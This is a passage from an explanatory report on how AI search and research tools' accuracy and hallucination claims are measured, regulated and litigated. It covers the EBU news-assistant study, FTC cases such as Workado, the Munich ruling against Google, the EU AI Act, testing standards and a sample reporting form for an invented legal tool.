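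In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, taken from real audience searches. They also asked it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Without knowing which assistant had written an answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

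By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The totals for each assistant show that more sourcing problems did not necessarily mean more accuracy problems. The first row, calculated from the published counts, leaves out misquotations.

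| Answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% |
| Any of the criteria | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% |

Gemini ranked last overall, though it could have ranked first on accuracy alone. It had the fewest serious factual errors but by far the most sourcing problems. It also had the most minor inaccuracies, and when misquotations are included, all four assistants had error rates between 18% and 22%.

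Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news, a mistake similar to the one in the overview about eating rocks. The answer linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, but the video contained none of the information.

In its press release, EBU (2025) described the accuracy problems as including "hallucinated details and outdated information". Under a narrow definition, only some of these would count as hallucinations. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer, which is a serious error but didn't involve making anything up. Perplexity invented quotations and attributed them to a trade union and to Birmingham City Council. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, but this figure includes real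 quotations with altered wording.

The choice of questions mattered here too. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. SimpleQA's questions are much more like the World Cup question than the earthquake one.

The broadcasters have a stake, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and were judging the treatment of their own journalism. To guard against exaggeration, they rechecked every significant problem that the journalists reported. In the BBC's tests alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later. Some of that improvement may come from easier questions, because the EBU had to choose them further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories.

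### Misleading health answers

Another way to test a search product is to look for single answers that could hurt someone. The Guardian found that AI Overviews gave misleading information about liver blood tests, which could lead patients to skip follow-up care, according to The Slop's *Millions of wrong answers per hour*, an article from an AI-run news site. Google removed the health overviews and said that it works to improve the system when problems arise. (The Slop needs checking too. It quotes a Google spokesperson dismissing "the findings" as unrealistic searches, a remark that the Times reported as a reply about people manipulating the results.)

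A good average doesn't rule out such cases. In the study by Xu and colleagues, health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at almost 95%. That figure comes from only 74 overviews, and the test could not detect missing warnings.

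## What the law requires of an accuracy claim

Google's statement that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" is defensible under one definition of hallucination and wrong under another. Researchers can leave that disagreement open, but a regulator investigating an advertisement has to decide whether it misled people. Under US law, the answer depends on what a reasonable buyer would take the claim to mean and whether the seller had evidence that the claim was true in that sense.

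### The US test for a deceptive claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. The law firm McDonald Hopkins summarises the FTC's long-standing test: a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. "Material" means likely to affect a decision, such as whether to buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim deceived anyone, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. The FTC also acts for business buyers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so a claim made only to hospitals or law firms is not exempt.

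The first step is to establish how its audience understands the claim. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, an advertisement aimed at specialists is judged by how a reasonable specialist would understand it. If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it intended another. A vendor therefore can't defend a "hallucination-free" claim just by showing that some researchers define the word its way. Critics who rely on a broader definition must show that a reasonable buyer would understand the word that way, and citing a paper that buyers haven't read isn't enough.

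A seller must also have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, so a test it runs after a complaint arrives is too late. A vendor that guesses its tool is 95% accurate breaks this rule even if the guess is right. How much evidence a seller needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If the seller refers to a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests show", it must have at least that evidence.

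The last step is to ask whether a qualifier changes the overall impression. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed small businesses and individuals cheques for $3.50. Small print on the back disclosed that cashing one meant signing up for a paid internet service. A federal appeals court found the mailing deceptive despite the disclosure. A qualifier can narrow a claim, as in "95% of answers to 500 tax questions were correct", but it can't contradict one. "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of a page would do little to correct the impression left by a headline that promised 100% accuracy.

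### Workado's 98%

In 2025 the FTC applied these rules to an accuracy percentage claimed by Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's analysis of the proposed settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed that the tool could tell human from AI-written text with over 98% accuracy, across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

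Workado took its underlying model from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit Truth in Advertising quotes the FTC's allegation that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado never tested whether it worked as well on the marketing text its customers submitted. When the model's developers tested it on non-academic text, it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written samples, according to the complaint quoted in CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities*.

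The 53.2% figure is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. The FTC's press release called it an "accuracy rate" of 53%, and the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But accuracy also depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, which a coin toss would do half the time. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts, it would correctly classify about 76% of an even mix of human and AI-written texts.

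This doesn't justify Workado's 98% claim. Even with no false alarms, a detector with that sensitivity would be at most 77% accurate on an even mix of human and AI text. It could reach 98% only if AI had written no more than about 4% of the texts, and a program that labelled every text "human" would then score 96%. The FTC didn't need to decide which mix was right, because it alleged that Workado lacked adequate evidence for the figure on the kind of text its customers used.

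Workado settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid nothing. The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, covers claims about any of its products for detecting AI-made content. Workado must not make misleading claims, and each time it makes or repeats a claim, it must have competent and reliable evidence that is sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. It must also keep the evidence, post a description of it on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement.

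CyberScoop takes this to mean that Workado must repeat its tests every time it makes the claim. The wording doesn't quite require that, since a recent test could support several advertisements. But an old test may no longer be enough once the detector changes or people start writing with new AI models. The same would apply to a legal or medical tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model but keeps the old accuracy percentage on its website.

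The order doesn't define accuracy or prescribe a test. The Texas settlement with Pieces deals more directly with disputed definitions, since it requires the company to disclose what an advertised metric means and how it was calculated.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which explains how Section 5 applies to companies that market AI systems. It is aimed mainly at companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives, but it also covers ordinary mistakes. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC accepts that a wrong output is not necessarily deceptive. A company may still deceive its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are, for example by stating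 a false error rate.

The FTC also discusses disclaimers, mainly for systems designed to pursue aims users wouldn't expect. A disclosure must be clear and conspicuous enough to change what consumers expect, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough. McDonald Hopkins reports that the agency supports its view of those expectations with a figure that people accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90% of the time. If that is close to right for a given product, its vendor can't safely assume that buyers will learn from "always check the sources" how often the answers are wrong.

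The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the proposal exceeds the agency's authority and would violate the First Amendment by letting the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. The free speech objection is serious when the outputs concern contested political questions, but it is much weaker against a check on an advertised error rate, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that the proposal creates no new legal obligations by itself.

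The FTC's other recent AI cases offer little guidance on definitions, because the alleged falsehoods were much cruder. One concerned "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations overheard by smart devices. According to the FTC, it used no voice data and consisted of resold email lists. Another, against Air AI, was largely about promised earnings and refunds. The agency has also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, because the complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone. Of the cases DiResta reviews, only Workado centered on an accuracy percentage.

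### "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations"

Under the US test, LexisNexis's best argument for its Lexis+ AI promise is that the buyers were lawyers, who would have taken "hallucinations" to mean nonexistent cases like those they had read about in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The promise covers citations, not answers, and the word "linked" narrows it further. A claim with this meaning is also easy to support with evidence, since software can check before an answer appears that each link opens a real document in the company's database.

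However, lawyers normally take a citation to mean that the source supports the sentence before it. When Lexis+ AI credited the fictional Judge Wilgarten with an opinion and linked to a real case by someone else, a lawyer could reasonably have called the citation made up. If "hallucination-free" promises that citations support what the tool attributes to them, one such answer would disprove "100%". LexisNexis could fairly dispute an average error rate by arguing that the Stanford questions were unusually hard, but a promise of 100% covers hard questions too.

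The qualifier "linked" appears in the claim itself, not in fine print, but it is weaker than it looks because a buyer has to know that a missing link means an unvalidated citation. LexisNexis said it explained this in the product, which many buyers would see only after choosing it.

A survey asking several hundred lawyers what they took the advertisement to promise could settle much of the dispute. US law sets no fixed threshold, but in false advertising cases it has often been enough for a fifth or a quarter of buyers to read the claim in the misleading way. A lawyer who had just heard about *Mata* would probably find the narrow reading more natural. LexisNexis could still lose, because the misleading reading only has to be reasonable.

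### "About 90%", based on how customers use it

Thomson Reuters's figure for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research is less ambiguous, so a dispute over it would mostly be about evidence. The company added "based on how our customers use it", which implied that it had tested a fair sample of its customers' questions. It would need such a test to support the claim.

Thomson Reuters appears to have a reasonable basis for its 90% accuracy claim. It tested its tool on hundreds of real research questions, whereas Workado had never tested its tool on the kind of text its customers used. If Thomson Reuters used 300 questions, the margin of error on a 90% result would be about three percentage points. The Stanford team's 42% result doesn't disprove the claim, because the team used deliberately difficult questions.

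The case against Thomson Reuters would start with the word "accurate". A lawyer would probably expect an accurate answer to be right and to have valid sources. If the company's graders counted refusals, partial answers or answers with small mistakes as accurate, the claim might be true only under a definition that buyers didn't know. The sample matters too, because "real" questions aren't necessarily typical, and someone may have picked those that were easiest to grade.

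A critic could also argue that the average omits something material. An omission can be deceptive if it leaves buyers with a false impression, and the tool did badly on the Stanford team's few questions about recent changes in the law. In its favor, Thomson Reuters warned in the qualifier that the figure depends on what customers ask. But a firm that mostly handles new legislation would still not know how far to adjust the figure.

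An FTC investigator could resolve most of this by demanding the questions, answers and grades. A buyer cannot demand them, because the general rule requires a company to have evidence but not to publish it. Judging by what is public, the 90% claim is easier to defend than LexisNexis's promise, although outsiders are less able to check it.

### When a false answer is the provider's own statement

Other rules apply when the answer itself is false and the person or company it describes sues. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted two related German publishers an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). The case concerns searches for the online shop Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overviews answer was that yes, the shop was known for dubious business practices, and it connected the shop with other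 companies.

Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites. The court disagreed, partly because the overview answered the question in its own words, organised the material under its own headings and advised readers what to do. It gave more weight to the overview's inclusion of statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the other companies, and the first, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno describes the theory of liability as unusual, though he considers the falsehood ordinary.

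The court thus considered whether the displayed links supported the statement when deciding whose statement it was, but judged whether it was false against the facts. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no evidence of one. When Google pointed to customer complaints on review sites, the court replied that these didn't establish that the complaints were true. A claim can therefore have a source and still be false in law. The judges treated "dubious business practices" as an opinion, but prohibited it too because it rested mainly on the false claim of a connection.

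Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. It compared overviews to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. It added that, contrary to what Google had told the court, overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

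In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a US court in Georgia gave more weight to warnings. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes, and he soon established that the story was untrue. The court also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor damages.

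*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the Munich judgment is a first-instance ruling in interim proceedings and that Google was set to appeal. Neither case was about an advertised error rate. But if a company tells buyers its answers are reliable and then tells a court that nobody should rely on them, its opponents have an obvious argument in both kinds of case.

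### Declaring accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state an accuracy figure, whether or not they advertise one. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. For example, if a high-risk research tool did much worse on questions about recent legislation, its provider would have to tell customers.

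The duty depends on a product's intended use and does not cover many of the products in dispute. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law. A legal research tool could therefore be high-risk when sold to courts but not when sold to law firms. Some vendors will probably try to use the Act's exception for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks.

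Medical software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, or a safety component of one. A program that suggests a diagnosis may well qualify, but a scribe that only drafts notes may not. General search summaries such as AI Overviews aren't on the list. The Act doesn't replace other remedies, as LG München I noted when it decided the publishers' claim under German law.

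The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as work for courts, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Even then, providers will have considerable freedom over what to declare. The Act doesn't define accuracy, set a minimum or specify a metric, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. One provider could declare the share of claims that the tool's sources support, and another the share of whole answers that experts accept, so their instructions might give 95% and 60% for equally good tools.

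## Writing a reliability claim that can be compared

If two tools are equally good but one provider declares 95% accuracy and the other 60%, buyers will prefer the first. A standard could prevent this by setting what counts as an error, how tools are tested, or which details vendors publish with a figure. Governments, standards bodies, lawyers and insurers have all begun working on this, but almost everything they have produced is voluntary.

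### Standards, charters and certificates

In January 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. The draft has a glossary, and NIST asked readers which other terms the field should standardize. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting a confidence interval or standard error. But testers still choose their own test, and that choice determines what counts as an error. NIST had not listed a final version among its announcements by early December.

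Other work at NIST suggests that a single official measure is unlikely. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and says that no one formula suits every evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for building tests customised to an organisation's needs.

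The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI-testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. Under the guide, a fair comparison must use the same scoring criteria and the same graders for every model. Prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. If software does the grading, testers should check it against human judgments on a representative sample.

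The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) goes further into the details of measurement in its draft standard ISO/IEC 23282, which covers the accuracy of language-processing systems. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft for comment in September. According to Genorma's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 23282*, the standard defines evaluation methods and sets requirements for how testers apply its metrics. That could stop two vendors from calculating the same named metric in different ways, but they could still choose different metrics. Another document, still a working group's draft, covers systems that write text in response to prompts and is ISO's closest match to the products in dispute.

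ISO standards are voluntary, but a European edition can carry legal weight. If the European Commission accepts a standard for the AI Act, authorities presume that providers that follow it meet the requirements it covers, which the Commission's *General FAQ* calls a "presumption of conformity". Work on these standards has been slow. In October 2025 the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC (2025), took exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including forming a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) attribute some of the difficulty to the varying outputs that the same AI system can give and to immature evaluation methods.

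In Britain, a group of legal technology specialists called Litig began a project after the Stanford study. CMS's *LITIG AI Benchmarking Initiative Workshop* (2024), a law firm's notes on the first meeting, lists four options in rising order of cost and value: a commitment to transparency, an agreed method, defined use cases, and a kitemark, or seal of quality. Participants worried that a demanding standard might stifle innovation and take too long to agree on. Artificial Lawyer's *Litig Calls on Industry to Sign Legal AI Charter* (2025) reports that a year later the group had a glossary, templates for describing use cases, and a transparency charter for vendors to sign. In health care, the Coalition for Health AI, a US group of hospitals and technology companies, offers developers a "model card" for describing a product's uses, risks and test results.

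AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Certified companies must have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to the copy of the rule in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. Fini's *AIUC-1*, a vendor's guide to the certificate, says that insurance backs it. An insurer that pays for mistakes has good reason to care how often they happen and how much they cost. But each test has its own scope and methods, so two certified products may have passed quite different tests.

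| Scheme | What it settles | What it leaves open | Who must use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Good practice in testing and reporting | The test and the definition of an error | Nobody |
| International Network guide | Same scoring rules and graders in a comparison | The test and the definition of an error | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 23282 (draft) | How to apply named metrics | Which metric and which questions | Nobody, though it may help show compliance with the AI Act |
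| Litig | Definitions of accuracy, error rate and hallucination | The test | Nobody; vendors may sign the charter |
| Coalition for Health AI | Headings for disclosure | The metric and the test | Nobody, unless a buyer insists |
| AIUC-1 | Outside testing every three months | The scope and method of the test | Companies that want the certificate |

### One definition, one test or full disclosure

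A shared definition would let buyers understand a claim without reading a page of methods. Litig's *Glossary* defines hallucination as content that is "factually incorrect, nonsensical, or entirely fabricated" but seems plausible. If the legal industry had used that definition in 2023, LexisNexis could hardly have advertised its citations as "hallucination-free" just because their links worked.

The same definition works less well for medical notes. Suppose an AI scribe adds that a patient has asthma, which is true but was never mentioned. Graders could argue about whether a true statement is "entirely fabricated". Checking the note against a transcript would avoid that argument. A similar check isn't enough for a legal answer, which has to match the current law as well as the text the tool retrieved. Each field needs its own reference, so a definition that covered every field would have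 to be vague.

A definition also doesn't determine which questions testers ask. Accuracy figures of 90% and 42% for the same tool can both be true if the testers asked different questions or treated partial answers differently. Litig's *Industry Collaboration around Benchmarking/Tracking Gen AI Accuracy etc*, which announced the project, treated this as impossible.

A shared test removes both differences and makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose tool A gets 345 of 500 questions right and tool B gets 365. If each tool answered its own random set of 500, the four-point gap has a margin of error of 5.6 points and could easily be luck. If both answered the same 500, most results will match, and only the mismatches affect the gap. If only B got 40 of the questions right and only A got another 20 right, the margin shrinks to 3 points, and B is probably better.

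The usual objection to a fixed test is that developers train for it. NIST is trying one remedy in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026. Volunteers submit models for testing on data they can't see, though the first three tasks all involve analysing images. Mistakes in hidden questions can go unnoticed until late. Near the end of its legal study, Vals AI found that one question named the wrong jurisdiction, and it had to discard the question because the vendors had already withdrawn access. A shared test may also end up measuring whatever is easy to mark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading favours skills a machine can score over those the tester wants to measure.

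Vendors can also decline to take part, as some did with Vals AI's research study, but large buyers can refuse to buy from those that do. When Canada offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a year's free use of an AI scribe, vendors had to qualify before clinicians could choose their products. A national advisory group set the requirements and took part in testing and live demonstrations. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that this was meant to save each province from repeating the work. Law firms could do something similar if enough of them agreed to buy only tools that were tested in the same way.

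Mandatory disclosure is the easiest of the three to introduce, because people only have to agree on what to reveal. It works for an AI scribe as well as for a search engine, and Texas has already imposed a version of it on Pieces. But a buyer may still be unable to compare two figures, even when both are carefully explained.

Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a prompt or setting. Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. In matched reports, outside testers supplied 16.6% of the details needed for reproduction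 and developers supplied none. These are mostly tests of general models, but vendors of legal and medical tools have no obvious reason to disclose more.

A legal duty would probably improve on that record, although companies could still choose which result to put in the headline. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight selected results, now largely define the state of the art. Vendors would help buyers more by publishing the number of responses in each category along with the percentage. Buyers could then recalculate the rate under a different definition, which would remove much of the need to agree on a single definition.

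### A form for reporting results

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that testers disclose a test's purpose and method, the exact version and settings tested, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. A form for reporting error rates also needs fields for omissions, severity, abstentions and the denominator. The example below is filled in for Quillmoor, an invented legal research tool.

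| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Quillmoor 4.2, web app, default settings |
| Date | 5–16 October 2026 |
| Task | Answer a US legal research question with citations, without follow-up questions |
| Source of questions | Random sample of customers' questions from September 2026, leaving out firms that don't let the vendor read their queries |
| Reference | The law on the day of the test, as researched by the graders, and the sources shown to the user |
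| Error types | False statement; misgrounded citation; no citation for a key point; omission of a point the lawyer needed |
| Severity rule | Severe if a lawyer who relied on the answer could miss a deadline or misstate the law to a court |
| Unit | Whole response, counted once, under the first error type that applies |
| Denominator | All 500 questions, or the 460 answers where stated |
| Abstentions | 40, listed separately |
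| Graders and agreement | Two lawyers graded every response and agreed on whether it was acceptable in 430 cases (86%, kappa 0.67); a third settled the rest |
| Sample size and interval | 500 questions, each asked once; 95% interval of 65% to 73% for acceptable answers |
| Who ran the test | An outside firm, paid by the vendor, which drew the sample itself |
| Access to raw outputs | 50 random responses and their grades are public; buyers can inspect the rest in confidence |

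The results go underneath as counts:

| Result | Responses | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: correct, complete and properly cited | 345 | 0 |
| False statement | 46 | 18 |
| True, but with a misgrounded citation | 23 | 4 |
| True, but with no citation for a key point | 14 | 0 |
| True and properly cited, but missing a needed point | 32 | 8 |
| Abstained | 40 | 0 |
| **Total** | **500** | **30** |

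Two of the 46 responses with false statements cited a case that doesn't exist.

Quillmoor's marketing department could honestly use any of these claims:

- "99.6% of answers contained no invented citations." (458 of 460 answers)
- "90% of answers contained no false statements." (414 of 460 answers)
- "69% of questions received a correct, complete and properly cited answer." (345 of 500 questions)

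Each claim is true because it specifies what was counted. The first would become misleading if someone shortened it to "99.6% hallucination-free". The third makes the best headline because it comes closest to what a lawyer wants to know before relying on the tool. Adding the 6% rate of severe errors would improve it. More than a quarter of those severe errors were omissions, which the first two claims don't cover.

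The counts also let a buyer apply someone else's rules. Magesh and colleagues accepted true answers that only partly addressed the question, so they would probably have called 75% of Quillmoor's responses accurate, 14% hallucinated and 11% incomplete. They found Westlaw's tool 42% accurate in 2024, but they chose difficult questions, so a buyer would have to test both tools on the same questions to learn which is better.

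Even with the form completed, a reader can't tell whether the tool would give the same answer tomorrow, because Quillmoor's tester asked each question only once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times, because a system that always fails on the same 30% of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails on a different 30% each time. With the first system, a law firm could learn which questions not to ask. The same researchers ran each task five times in their own tests of 14 models and found that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

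The sample also leaves out firms that keep their queries private. If those firms tend to do more complex work, 69% is too high for them. A tester could check by asking a few of them for old queries with client details removed.

### Contracts, updates, costs and influence

Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing test results. The practice dates to the early 1980s, when David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published unflattering results for Oracle's database. Oracle's licence later prohibited customers from publishing benchmarks without permission, and other database companies copied this "DeWitt clause". In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a similar restriction, finding its wording deceptive. US rules adopted in 2020 barred makers of certified health record software from restricting what users say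 about matters such as usability and security, but the rules may not cover a separate AI scribe, which might not be certified.

A vendor doesn't need such a clause if it can refuse access, as Thomson Reuters at first refused the Stanford team. Customers have access, so they are in a better position than academics to test a product. Before they sign, when they have the most bargaining power, they should ask for a written right to test the product and share the results with other customers.

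Confidentiality is a more legitimate obstacle. The Law Gazette (2026) reported in June that there were still no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI because the material is confidential. Real questions can reveal a client's plans, and published questions can leak into training data. ISED suggests withholding a large share of the questions while explaining how the testers created and checked them. Quillmoor's arrangement, with a small public sample and supervised access to the rest, would let a sceptical buyer check the grading without exposing every question.

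Products also change faster than people can grade them. If two lawyers each grade 500 responses at 20 minutes per response, they need about 333 hours in total. At $200 an hour, that costs about $67,000, not including the time to settle disagreements. Repeating this every month would cost $800,000 a year, and the vendor might still replace the model before the results appeared.

A vendor could reduce the testing by running a full test after each major change and checking 100 new responses each month. The monthly check would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that an update had broken something but not to detect a slow decline. A judge model could grade more responses, provided that people keep checking its grades. Whatever the schedule, the vendor should publish the version and test date with the figure, and withdraw the figure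 when it no longer applies to the product on sale.

Vendors know best what customers ask and where their systems fail, so excluding them from defining errors would be a mistake. Thomson Reuters proposed a consortium to develop legal benchmarks, and Litig invites vendors to take part in its work. But vendors also have the most to gain from a convenient definition. A publisher with reliable links would benefit from a definition that counts only broken links as errors, and a scribe company whose notes are short would benefit from one that ignores omissions.

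Testers can have conflicts of interest too. Vals AI disclosed that at least one participant in its research study was also a customer. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account but doesn't remove it. A better protection is to settle the definitions before anyone sees the results, and to give buyers more votes on them than vendors get.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer who can't get a completed form can still learn a lot by asking for the information it would contain. The right-hand column lists answers that should worry them.

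| Question | A poor answer |
|---|---|
| What did you count as an error, and what did you leave out? | "We use the industry-standard definition of hallucination." |
| How many responses are behind the percentage, and how many fell into each category? | "The data is proprietary, but the result is well over 95%." |
| Where did the questions come from, and who chose them? | "Our experts selected a representative set." |
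| How often did the tool decline to answer, and how did you score that? | "It only answers when it's confident." |
| Who graded the answers, and how often did they agree before discussing them? | "Our AI evaluator checks every response." |
| Which version did you test, and what has changed since? | "The product is improving all the time." |
| On which kinds of question does it do worst? | "We haven't seen any particular weaknesses." |
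| May we test it and share the results with other customers? | "Our terms don't allow benchmarking, but we can offer references." |
| Will you put the figure in the contract? | "The figure is for information only." |

Some of these replies may be true. An AI evaluator may grade well, but the vendor should be able to say how many of its grades people checked and how many of those were wrong. The first reply is a warning sign, because no industry-standard definition exists. A refusal to put the figure in the contract is less worrying, since a vendor can't control what its customers ask. The vendor could still promise to repeat the test after major updates and let customers leave if the result falls below an agreed level.

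Buyers can also run their own small test. A law firm could take 100 research questions that its lawyers have already answered, update the answers, and put the questions to the tool. If 83 of the responses are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, as in an example ISED uses. The firm could then reject the vendor's claim of 95% for its kind of work, but not a claim of 87%.
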